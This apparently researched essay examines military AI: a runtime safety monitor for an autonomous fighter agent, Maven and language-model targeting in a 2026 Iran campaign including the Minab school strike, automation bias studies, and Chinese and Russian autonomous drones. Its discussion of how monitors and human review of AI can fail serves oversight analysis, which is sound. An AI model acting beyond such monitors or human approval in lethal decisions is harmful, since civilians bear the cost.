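Kendall's warning about humans in the loop applies much less to the decision to attack than to flying. Two aircraft closing at 1,200 miles an hour have two minutes before they meet if they detect each other 40 miles apart. A pilot could use some of that time to check the target and authorise an attack, then leave the flying to the agent. Even in a gunfight, the agent needs its speed for aiming, which takes a second or two, and the pilot can identify the opponent beforehand. Time would run short if many aircraft arrived at once or jamming cut the link to the escort. The Air Force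 would therefore have to decide in advance whether an escort without a link may fire.

### Is testing within limits enough?

Air forces already send human pilots into combat without fully knowing how they think. Aerospace America reports that Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the Air Combat Evolution program, compared flying with the AI to flying with a student, whose thoughts an instructor cannot always guess. Instructors pass students largely on how they fly, and it seems reasonable to judge an agent the same way, although an instructor can question a student after landing and a squadron's pilots don't all have the same blind spots. If fifty aircraft carry the same network, an enemy who finds one weakness can use it against all of them.

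The more serious objection is that combat is not limited to the tested conditions. Hobbs and colleagues planned a flight test in daylight and clear weather, with almost no other traffic and a lead aircraft flying a manoeuvre agreed in advance. This is sensible for a first test, but an enemy will attack at night, hide in cloud and jam sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) predicts that future agents will face far harder conditions, including real sensors and uncooperative opponents.

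The monitor answers part of this objection well. Because it works independently of the agent, engineers can test it against the worst commands they can think of, as the pilot did with Guardrails, without predicting what the agent will do in every fight. It still depends on correct sensor data and a good model of the aircraft. A fighter with a damaged wing, for example, may be unable to make the pull-up that the model predicts.

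No limit prevents an agent from choosing the wrong target the way a minimum altitude keeps it from hitting the ground. Engineers can confine attacks to a certain area or a certain type of aircraft, but a friendly aircraft may enter the area or look like an enemy one. Testing within limits can therefore justify letting an opaque agent fly, but it is a much weaker reason to let the agent decide whom to attack.

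Commanders may also be tempted to loosen the limits in war. If a rival's fighters can pull 9 g and attack head-on, a force that limits its own to 7 g and 500 feet may lose fights it could have won. Wider limits might be worth the risk when nobody is aboard, but the earlier tests would no longer cover how the aircraft flies. Even after the F-16 flights of 2026, Valpiani, by then a general, told DARPA that "many hard questions remain" about how far people can trust AI in real combat.

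## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

The American staff who chose targets in Iran in 2026 usually had much longer for each decision than the seconds or minutes that missile crews and safety pilots have, but they had thousands to make. The campaign, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, began alongside Israeli attacks on 28 February. That morning at least one American missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The public evidence points mainly to an old database entry and to commanders who did not have it checked, although many people suspected AI.

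### From sensors to a target list

Most of these staff worked with the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir makes. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) lists satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports among its sources, and puts Maven behind almost all of 13,500 American strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe what such platforms do in general. For a single target, the work goes roughly like this:

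1. The platform gathers images, radar tracks, reports and the positions of friendly forces, and links the items that concern the same place.
2. Image-recognition networks mark objects that may be targets. An existing intelligence database may already have a label for the place.
3. A user moves the mark into a queue of possible targets.
4. The software puts the queue in order of the commander's priorities and suggests which unit could best attack each target.
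5. Once a person approves, the software writes the order in the right format and sends it to the unit.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the middle of this process in a Palantir video in March. According to KTVZ, he said staff had previously used eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand.

The second step can fail because a network misreads a picture or because a database label is out of date. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. Current models are probably better. But a database label may have been right when an analyst typed it and wrong ten years later, and better image recognition won't correct it unless someone compares the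 label with a recent picture.

Language models arrived later. A guest on PBS explained that older military models each did one task with data for that task, whereas a language model can draw on satellite images, social media and intercepted messages to recommend targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon was by then trying to remove, and that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The published accounts do not say whether "suggested" means that Claude summarised files on known sites, such as a naval base, or found sites nobody knew about, which is a very different task.

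### What the XVIII Airborne Corps saved

The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tested Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. By 2022 Maven was central to the corps's targeting, and 20 soldiers were doing the work of 2,000. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg reported in 2024 that one of the corps's targeting officers could sign off on about 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one about every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour, or one every two minutes, without it.

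Neither figure measures whether the decisions were right. The staffing comparison is loose because it sets a corps in 2022 against the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and better sensors and networks may account for some of the reduction in staff. But even if the reduction due to AI is much smaller, it frees many more people than the hundred or so needed to spend ten minutes checking each of Maven's 5,000 possible targets a day.

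### The tempo of Epic Fury

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the joint attack struck more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. The best figure for a longer period comes from Stanley, who credited Maven at a conference in September with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That averages 342 targets a day, or about one every four minutes, so the first day's total was roughly three times the daily average.

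Maven could apparently supply 5,000 targets a day, nearly 15 times the average number of daily strikes. This suggests that something other than the software limited the pace, such as aircraft, weapons or the supply of targets worth hitting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that faster targeting will make artillery units run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. Stanley himself wondered whether American supply chains could sustain such a rate for months. If a target is already waiting for an aircraft, a ten-minute review does not delay the strike.

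The pace also did not bring a quick victory. Nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tanker operators would risk the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Winning engagements quickly has not been enough to win the war, though one war cannot refute the claim that the faster side wins an engagement.

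### The arithmetic of review

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which makes it sound as if nobody could have checked them. But reviewers work side by side. Ten minutes for each target comes to about 167 hours of work, and seven reviewers working round the clock can do that in a day. The number of posts to fill is the number of targets per day, times the hours each review takes, divided by 24:

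| Review per target | Posts, first day (1,000 targets) | People, in three shifts | Posts, average day (342 targets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7 | 21 | 3 |
| 1 hour | 42 | 126 | 15 |
| 4 hours | 167 | 501 | 57 |

For a force with over 100,000 Maven users, even the last row is not an impossible number.

This calculation, however, assumes that targets arrive evenly. If 300 of them came in during one hour, seven reviewers would need about seven hours to clear them. It also counts only the targets that forces struck, but staff have to review the ones they reject too. Ten minutes is enough only if the evidence is already available. A reviewer who needs a new satellite image may have to wait hours for it.

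Skilled staff are harder to find than additional staff. It takes years to train someone who can tell a barracks from a school on an overhead image, someone who reads Persian, or a lawyer who knows the rules on targeting. Doubling the staff with beginners might only produce more approvals, without better checks on the targets.

Extra reviewers also don't help with a mobile launcher that will drive off in five minutes and may fire before anyone finds it again. But buildings don't move, and the United States chose when the war began. In one working week before the war, 25 people dividing up the first 1,000 targets could have spent an hour on each.

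### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood inside the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. AP (2026) reconstructed the attack and found that the building had belonged to the base until it was fenced off and turned into a school over a decade ago. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on the morning of the attack, and teachers telephoned parents to fetch their children. Many children were still waiting when the first missile struck at around 11:20. A teacher who survived said that a second hit the building less than a minute later. The attack struck at least five buildings in the compound.

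Iranian state media soon reported 168 deaths, and some later reports gave 168 as the number of children killed. In April a local prosecutor lowered the total to 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. The most careful independent count is by Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties. It identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and keeps 168 as its upper limit.

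The US government has never formally accepted responsibility. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." But the Israeli military told Human Rights Watch (2026) that it knew of no Israeli strikes in the area, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. According to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), the Pentagon's first assessments, finished within a week, indicated that the United States had hit the school.

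In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile or damage from the attack on the base. This fits American officials' statements to reporters that the missile went where they aimed it but they were wrong about what was there. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

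### What people knew, and when

At least one American analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike. A US official told AP that the finding did not reach enough other staffs and agencies, so the people who developed the target did not know about it. Military databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

Three sources told CNN that senior officers received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). Two of them said commanders ignored the warnings out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the lists at the start of the war. The warnings appeared in the software staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before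 deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. All of this comes from anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has not published its own findings.

A third safeguard had weakened. The Pentagon keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and mosques, which its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had been updating. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told AP that the lists were known to be out of date and that the updating stopped when Hegseth cut the office's staff. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the wider programme in 2025, including its real-time mapping of where civilians were. More staff might still have missed this school, but they would have had a better chance of finding it.

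Unlike the Patriot crew, the commanders felt pressure from a deadline that their own side had set, for a building that had been a school for about ten years.

### What part AI played

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* identifies outdated intelligence, rather than AI itself, as the likely cause. Both could be right, because Maven could have based its recommendation on outdated intelligence.

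A planner might have copied the old entry into the list by hand, and Maven did little more than store it. Or the software might have ranked the site highly because the database labelled it a Guard naval base and the commander wanted naval bases, in which case AI would have prioritized a human error. Or a model might have made a new error by failing to detect a playground in recent images. AI may also have contributed even if it never processed this target, by producing so many targets that commanders became less willing to stop and check any of them.

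*The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) warns about opacity. Opacity would hamper an investigation of a model that misread an image, but if the fault was an outdated label, anyone with access to the database could find it in minutes.

An explanation on the screen might even have done harm. "Recommended because the database lists a Revolutionary Guard naval base here" would have accurately described why the software recommended the target, and it would have sounded convincing. But the officer needed to know when somebody had last looked at the building. If the reports about the alerts are correct, that information was available, and the failure was in deciding what to do with it.

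### The records that would settle it

Several records could narrow down the possibilities. Except for the interviews, the holders given here are a guess from who runs each system:

| Record | What it could settle | Probable holder |
|---|---|---|
| History of the site's database entry, and the analyst's note | Who knew about the school, and where the knowledge stopped | Defense Intelligence Agency and other intelligence bodies |
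| Maven's log for the site | Whether a person or the software first proposed it, and who saw or dismissed an alert | Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office, perhaps Palantir |
| Any language-model inputs and outputs about the site | Whether the model had the old file, the analyst's note, or neither | The same |
| Approvals and legal review | What the approving officers had in front of them, and for how long | Central Command |
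| Interviews with those involved | Why nobody waited for a fresh check | Central Command |

CNN's sources say Central Command has "locked down" the interviews, so that only a handful of officers can read them. Commanders still ordering strikes therefore could not learn from them. By early July, the Pentagon had not asked the Defense Intelligence Agency for the detailed review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official, however, told CNN that the independent investigation replaced that review. Investigators submitted their findings in April, and Central Command then wanted to look further into failures that went back years.

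There may be no record of whether AI was involved. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* reports that the Pentagon, when asked about civilian deaths in strikes in Iraq in 2024, replied that it could not determine whether its forces had used AI. This answer is remarkable because the department had adopted traceability as a principle in 2020. A single field in each target's file, showing which software had proposed or ranked the target, would have been enough to answer the question.

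Congress has not filled the gap. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told reporters that he already had enough to do and was "not looking for detail like that", according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. Ansari's proposed *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would require the Pentagon to report on its use of AI in the Iran strikes between 28 February and 10 June, within 60 days of the bill becoming law.

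### The September hearing and the Pentagon's changes

Oliverio reports that witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The hearing was apparently the one announced in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body. The witnesses' point is strong, because an officer can sign off on a strike without having any means of discovering a reason to refuse it.

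The Pentagon usually replies that people make the decisions. In March Cooper wrote that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI could turn work that took hours or days "into seconds". Officials repeated in September that Maven neither selects nor removes targets by itself. Even if that is true, it does not answer the witnesses, who asked how well the people making the decisions can check the AI's output.

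Central Command's changes to Maven are a better answer. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes after Minab. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information, which could reveal a school, and review planned targets more strictly before a strike. The Pentagon has therefore used AI to slow some targeting decisions, and software that can read thousands of documents to fill a target list can also find a forgotten note in them.

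But Maven still cannot correct the underlying databases, so an old error remains for the next program that uses them. The flags could also create false confidence. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian buildings and the new checks catch 18. The other two would then look safer to strike than before, because the software checked them and did not flag them.

### Automation bias

How readily people accept such a result depends partly on what they know about AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested.

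People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in their own ability and how the adviser was described.

If soldiers behave similarly, a short course on a new system could make matters worse by moving them from suspicion to overconfidence. Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 in September, so a large share must be fairly new to it. However, the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no commander waiting and no lives at stake.

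In a simulation reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook and colleagues, participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians and decide whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, which made them considerably less accurate.

Serving officers may be more sceptical. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed students at two American war colleges for *AI and the future of warfare* (2023), and found that their trust in AI depended on, among other things, how people would supervise it and how well it performed. This is somewhat reassuring, but the survey measured what officers think about AI in general, and automation bias appears when tired people have to review dozens of targets an hour.

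Automation bias alone does not explain Minab. Commanders may have accepted the software's target list too easily, but they also reportedly disregarded its warnings. If they had trusted the warnings too, they would have had the target checked.

### Twenty seconds a name

The best-known account of hasty approval comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising an attack, mostly to confirm the person was a man. The officers knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

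The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people forces could attack. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack complied with international law. This conflicts less than it seems to with the officers' account, which described what they did rather than the military's rules. A 20-second glance may formally count as an independent examination.

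Here too, the number of names alone did not make the haste necessary. Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes one person 26 working days. At ten minutes each, it takes 154 people one working week, and a large army at war could find that many people if it considered the checks important. But unlike a school building, a person moves about, so carefully checking who someone is does not establish who else will be in the house that night.

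### Slowing only the irreversible steps

A possible compromise is to let software work as fast as it can where people can undo a mistake, such as a wrong mark on a map that an analyst can fix in a few minutes. Time would be added only where they cannot, such as before a missile strike. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula draws a similar line in Task & Purpose between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it.

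Rechecking old files on buildings appears feasible. If 300 of the first 1,000 targets were buildings with files more than a year old, and each needed two hours of fresh work, the check would take 600 hours, or one week for 15 people. Mobile launchers would go through a faster check instead, because the danger with them comes from delay.

But Minab shows a limit to pausing before approval. The error was already years old when an officer approved the strike, and another hour with a file that labeled the site a "naval base" would probably have led to the same decision. A pause helps only if it brings in something new, such as a recent image or an analyst who has not seen the label. Also, although anyone could take a target off the list, in practice nobody wanted to be the one holding up the list once the war had started.

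A warning that commanders can dismiss is therefore not enough. The software could hold back any building whose file is out of date until a named officer either records a new check or accepts responsibility for going without one. The officer could still override it in an emergency, and investigators would know who had done so and why. However, some real military sites would survive the first day, when surprise matters most, and might be used to kill Americans or their allies. A commander could reasonably take the risk of relying on an old file to strike a missile battery, but would have much less reason to strike a building beside a naval base without waiting a day for a new check.

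The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would apply controls earlier in the process by having the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, this would also address target selection. The change would close the gap in oversight between weapons and recommendation software, but senior review of a platform would not reveal one wrong entry among thousands in a database.

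*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public account whenever a strike causes grave harm to civilians. Halting the whole campaign would give Iran a reason to place civilians near its bases or to invent casualties. A narrower pause would be easier to defend. Within a week of the Minab strike, officials had evidence that old intelligence was partly to blame, and by then American forces had probably struck more than 2,000 targets. They could have suspended attacks on buildings for which the intelligence was equally old and continued with the rest.

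## What China and Russia field and say about opaque AI

A common objection to extra checks on American targeting is that rivals will do without them. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, a former deputy commander of US Army Futures Command, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people with AI, whereas the US military does not. He gave the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its AI-enabled sensor detects movement, but named no actual weapon or programme. The example also supports only half of the speed argument, because a gun that fires at anything that moves is autonomous but not opaque.

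A former Pentagon software chief warned in 2021 that the United States had already lost the AI contest to China. Most Chinese defence experts who write about AI seem to believe the United States is ahead, and some make Coffman's accusation against the Americans. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology warned that a "hegemonic country" with autonomous weapons would be more willing to intervene abroad. Each side can therefore cite the other as a reason to hurry.

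### Chinese writing on speed and explanation

Four studies give a better idea of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) thinks and wants. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) looks for the obstacles Chinese experts see. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on targeting and logistics. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) counts themes in the PLA's official newspaper, and *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines what the PLA has asked companies to supply.

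| Study | Material | Period | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, 59 of them on obstacles to military AI | 2020–2022 | Authors may not know about, or may not discuss, secret work |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles from 16 journals, plus officers' statements and press reports | January 2024–July 2025 | Academic ideas may differ from what units do |
| Lim | About 57,000 newspaper articles on AI, command or party control | January 2018–June 2026 | Keyword counts, from a paper that prints only authorised views |
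| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 requests for bids | January 2023–December 2024 | No classified requests, and many small projects |

Chinese officers do write about speed, as one would expect from the argument. Major General Zeng Haiqing described intelligent systems that shorten Boyd's loop and make "instant kills" possible. Two authors from an air-defence brigade proposed a system rather like a taxi app. Commanders would publish a list of targets without assigning weapons. Software would compare the available weapons, estimate the damage each would do, assign the tasks and complete the kill chain autonomously. But Wang and colleagues found only concepts for speeding up decisions this way, and no evidence of concrete applications or published results.

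Other Chinese experts, writing in the articles Bresnick sampled, call poor explainability one of the main bottlenecks in AI, blame neural networks for it, and warn against using unexplainable software for nuclear command or early warning. Some doubt that officers will trust recommendations they cannot understand. Others fear losing control of a system and escalating a conflict, or hitting civilians or friendly forces. The experts also think China is poorly placed to find these faults by testing. It lacks testing standards for military AI, has not fought a war in more than four decades, and trains its software partly on data from exercises milder than combat.

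Much of this is self-interest. A weapon that its own soldiers distrust, or that attacks them, is bad for any military. Many of these writers want explainable AI because they think it would make the PLA fight better, whereas people who argue for speed tend to see explanation as a burden that a less scrupulous rival can avoid.

It is harder to know what share of Chinese experts has these doubts, because Bresnick concentrated on the 59 articles that discussed obstacles. The studies also seem to disagree about escalation. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites fear that AI could make wars more likely or harder to control, but Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation or to AI acting out of control. Differences between the samples may explain much of this. Several of Bresnick's search terms paired AI with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability", so his search was bound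 to find people who think about escalation. Wang and colleagues read many technical papers on subjects such as tracking ships and planning routes for drones, where there was little reason to mention it.

The doubters still generally favour developing these systems, because they see AI as the PLA's best chance of overtaking the United States. They recommend better data, common standards and more testing.

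### The official line on human control

The PLA publicly insists that people make the decisions. The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025) reports that an article in the PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, argued on New Year's Eve 2024 that AI must remain a tool guided by human judgment. A later PLA Daily article, covered by the South China Morning Post, warned that AI might flatter commanders by confirming what they already believed. Liu Kui, from the Nanjing Army Command College, wrote that AI models cannot take responsibility, so their users must understand the models' limits and settle who is accountable. An officer at an army college in Nanjing had predicted the battlefield "singularity" eight years earlier.

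Lim found that articles that assign the final decision, or responsibility for it, to the human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles that mention AI rose from 967 to 2,513, so the share making this point went from about 5% to 6%. The PLA has not dropped this position as its enthusiasm for AI has grown, but most articles on AI don't mention it.

The newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces. Its articles show what the institution is willing to commit itself to in print, which may differ from what officers believe or would do in combat. A commander can also satisfy the position while understanding very little about the software. One who approves a list of targets from an opaque system has made the final decision, as has an American officer who signs off on a target every 45 seconds.

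### What the PLA buys and displays

The PLA's requests for bids show that it is experimenting very widely with AI. Probasco and colleagues found requests for software to recognise targets on land, at sea and in space. Most of the requests on targeting concerned finding, fixing and tracking, which is also where American forces mainly use AI. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Others were for software that gathers news and social media to predict political events.

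Many of the projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were prototypes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons. A request shows what an army wants, and some of these projects have probably failed. Secret programmes could be well ahead of those in the public documents.

China's military parade on 3 September 2025 included "unmanned intelligent" forces, and the PLA has released footage of its GJ-11 drone flying with a crewed J-20 fighter. In January 2026 state television reported that one operator at the National University of Defense Technology could control more than 200 drones, which flew in formation and divided up tasks such as reconnaissance.

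If that operator divided ten minutes equally among 200 drones, each would get three seconds. Nobody can approve targets carefully at that rate, so a force that armed such a swarm would have to add operators, let people approve targets for whole groups, or let the drones choose. The problem comes from the number of drones and would arise even if they flew slowly. The television report is good evidence that the PLA can coordinate many drones, but not that it lets them choose what to attack.

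### Why a centralised command might want more control

China's leader, Xi Jinping, has removed many of the people who would supervise these systems. Of the six men he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022, five are gone, and the one who remains spent his career in party discipline. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables", meaning officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand orders, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for weak officers.

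A leader who dismisses generals because he doubts their loyalty has strong reasons to dislike a weapon that may do something nobody ordered. Near Taiwan, one unauthorised shot could start a war. He would want to limit such weapons, stop them and find out afterwards what they had done. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* adds that centralised decision-making may limit the PLA's use of decision-support software. If headquarters must approve every recommendation, the software's speed matters little. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* lists political risk among the obstacles to AI in command, which PLA researchers regard as a distant prospect.

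But Xi can keep control from the top without junior officers understanding the AI they use. He therefore has more reason to want AI that is "governable", in the Pentagon's term, than AI those officers can explain. He might prefer a machine to an officer, since it gives every brigade the same answer and cannot conspire against him. Centralisation makes China less likely to let weapons act on their own, but it could leave the people nearest to those weapons with less say over their use.

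Lim identifies a further problem that explanations would not solve. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear may report only good news, and planning software will treat their reports as facts. If a brigade reports 90 launchers ready when it has 60, the software will plan a salvo with 90. Its explanation will correctly trace that number to the brigade's report, but the report will be false, as the naval-base label at Minab was. Systems that rely on cameras and sonar are much less exposed to false reports.

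Published doubts are also a weak guide to what the PLA would do in a war, because they were written in peacetime and under censorship. The US Army dropped its own warning about Patriot's automatic mode once Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived in 1991. Chinese commanders with a similar warning in their manuals might well do the same. The writings do show that the PLA, too, expects problems from fielding software it does not understand.

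### The V2U

The evidence on Russia is better because Ukrainians have taken its drones apart. The V2U is a small attack drone that destroys itself when it strikes. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), its first known use in combat was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025. By mid-May, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us, estimated that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day.

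Ukraine's military intelligence service published details of the electronics that June. *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI* reports that the drone carries a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial processor that can run image-recognition software. The drone has only one satellite-navigation module, which the intelligence service thinks is because Ukrainian jamming had made satellite navigation unreliable.

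The V2U finds its way by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain (Kohanets, *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*). Its software then searches the picture for a target and steers the drone into it. Bondar (2026) reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that intercepted V2Us lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. Groups of V2Us seem to coordinate by looking at markings on each other, without needing radio.

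Other evidence suggests that a person sometimes flies the V2U. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cites Ukrainian intelligence that an operator can pilot it through its camera, which requires a working link. The Russians have changed the design over time, so both accounts may be right about different drones. A V2U without the link is an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition.

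How well it works is much less clear, and there appears to be no public figure for how often it hits a military target. Calibre Defence considers it very achievable for such software to recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers, because they look unlike anything else on the battlefield. But both armies also drive civilian vehicles to and from the front, and a camera can hardly tell a soldier's van from a civilian's unless it sees people in uniform get in. The OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records attacks on groups of people, including at markets. It does not establish whether the software misclassified them as soldiers, whether it had learned to attack any group of people, or whether somebody had sent the drone there.

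At 40 drones a day, an error rate of 2 in 100 would mean about 24 attacks a month on the wrong target. The Russians may not know their own error rate, because a drone with no link sends back no data before it explodes. Beskrestnov believed they were using these flights to train the software, which would require some images to reach them, perhaps from linked V2Us or from other drones observing the attacks. The Ukrainian evidence is also skewed, because the V2Us available to examine are usually ones that failed.

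TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes another Russian drone, which struck a Ukrainian facility and contained a camera and a computer but no visible control antenna. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, a Ukrainian general claims that an upgraded Shahed, a long-range attack drone, finds targets and picks the most valuable. A missing antenna is fairly good evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end of its flight. A powerful processor is weaker evidence, because it shows what software the drone could run but not what that software does.

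These weapons were not typical in 2025. ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine learning still generally needed an operator to identify the target or provide other guidance. Activists at the UN talks in November 2026 likewise said drones that strike independently were in use in a few places but not yet widespread.

### Jamming as the reason for autonomy

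Ukraine faces the same problem with its own radio links. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, it used small drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators chose the final targets on their screens, but each drone could correct its course after losing the signal, prioritise targets with onboard software and detonate by itself. Ukraine used AI to carry out a decision that a person had already made. This was easier than the V2U's task, because bombers parked on a known airfield aren't mixed in with civilian vehicles.

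If a drone is flying towards a vehicle at 100 kilometres an hour and a jammer cuts its link 300 metres away, the operator loses contact for the last 11 seconds. Software can guide the drone for those seconds by tracking the vehicle the operator has already chosen, so a person has still selected the target. If jammers cover the last 20 kilometres, the drone flies for 12 minutes without contact. If the vehicle has moved by then, either the drone picks another target or the flight is wasted.

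Twelve minutes is enough time for an officer to study a picture, ask a colleague and read an explanation, but the officer has no picture. The V2U would still be useful if it took a minute over each choice, so it doesn't need to choose faster than a person. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot disrupt, so people can control them all the way to the target. A cable does not speed up decisions, so its use suggests that the main problem is jamming.

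Russia has therefore fielded opaque weapons, as the speed argument predicts, but largely for a reason other than speed. This changes how an opponent should respond. To protect itself from the V2U, Ukraine needs guns, nets, decoys and interceptors, not a drone that chooses targets faster. The pressure on Ukraine to build autonomous drones comes from Russian jammers, and would be just as strong if Russia used no AI.

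A ship's crew with 13 seconds to act might at least glance at a one-line reason on a screen, but a drone without a link cannot show anyone even that. A commander can still learn before launch which vehicles the software confuses, and limit the area and length of the search. The stored terrain photographs could help enforce the area limit if the drone had to stop searching whenever it no longer recognised the ground. Records are harder to keep, because the drone would have to send them in a short burst before it destroys itself.

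China would probably face this problem in a war over Taiwan. Some of the experts in Bresnick's sample complain that jamming breaks the links between drones and ground stations, and some of them recommend more autonomy. Others prefer better networks, which would keep people in contact with the weapons.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

If rivals are pushing each other towards weapons that neither fully trusts, they could agree to stop. The United States and China did so in a very limited way in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

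The statement is not a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's command system to see whether it is true. But it can last without inspectors, because each country has its own reasons to keep to it and gives up little by doing so. A government that let software launch its missiles would gain a few minutes at most and risk destruction through a programming error.

The agreement on human control over the launch decision does not cover the steps before it, such as early warning. If an opaque early-warning system reports 20 incoming missiles, a president who orders a launch has kept human control over the decision but may have had no way to check the warning. Some of the Chinese writers objected to unexplainable AI in early warning because of this danger. A fuller agreement could require that people be able to see the radar and satellite data behind any such alert.

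### The decision in Geneva

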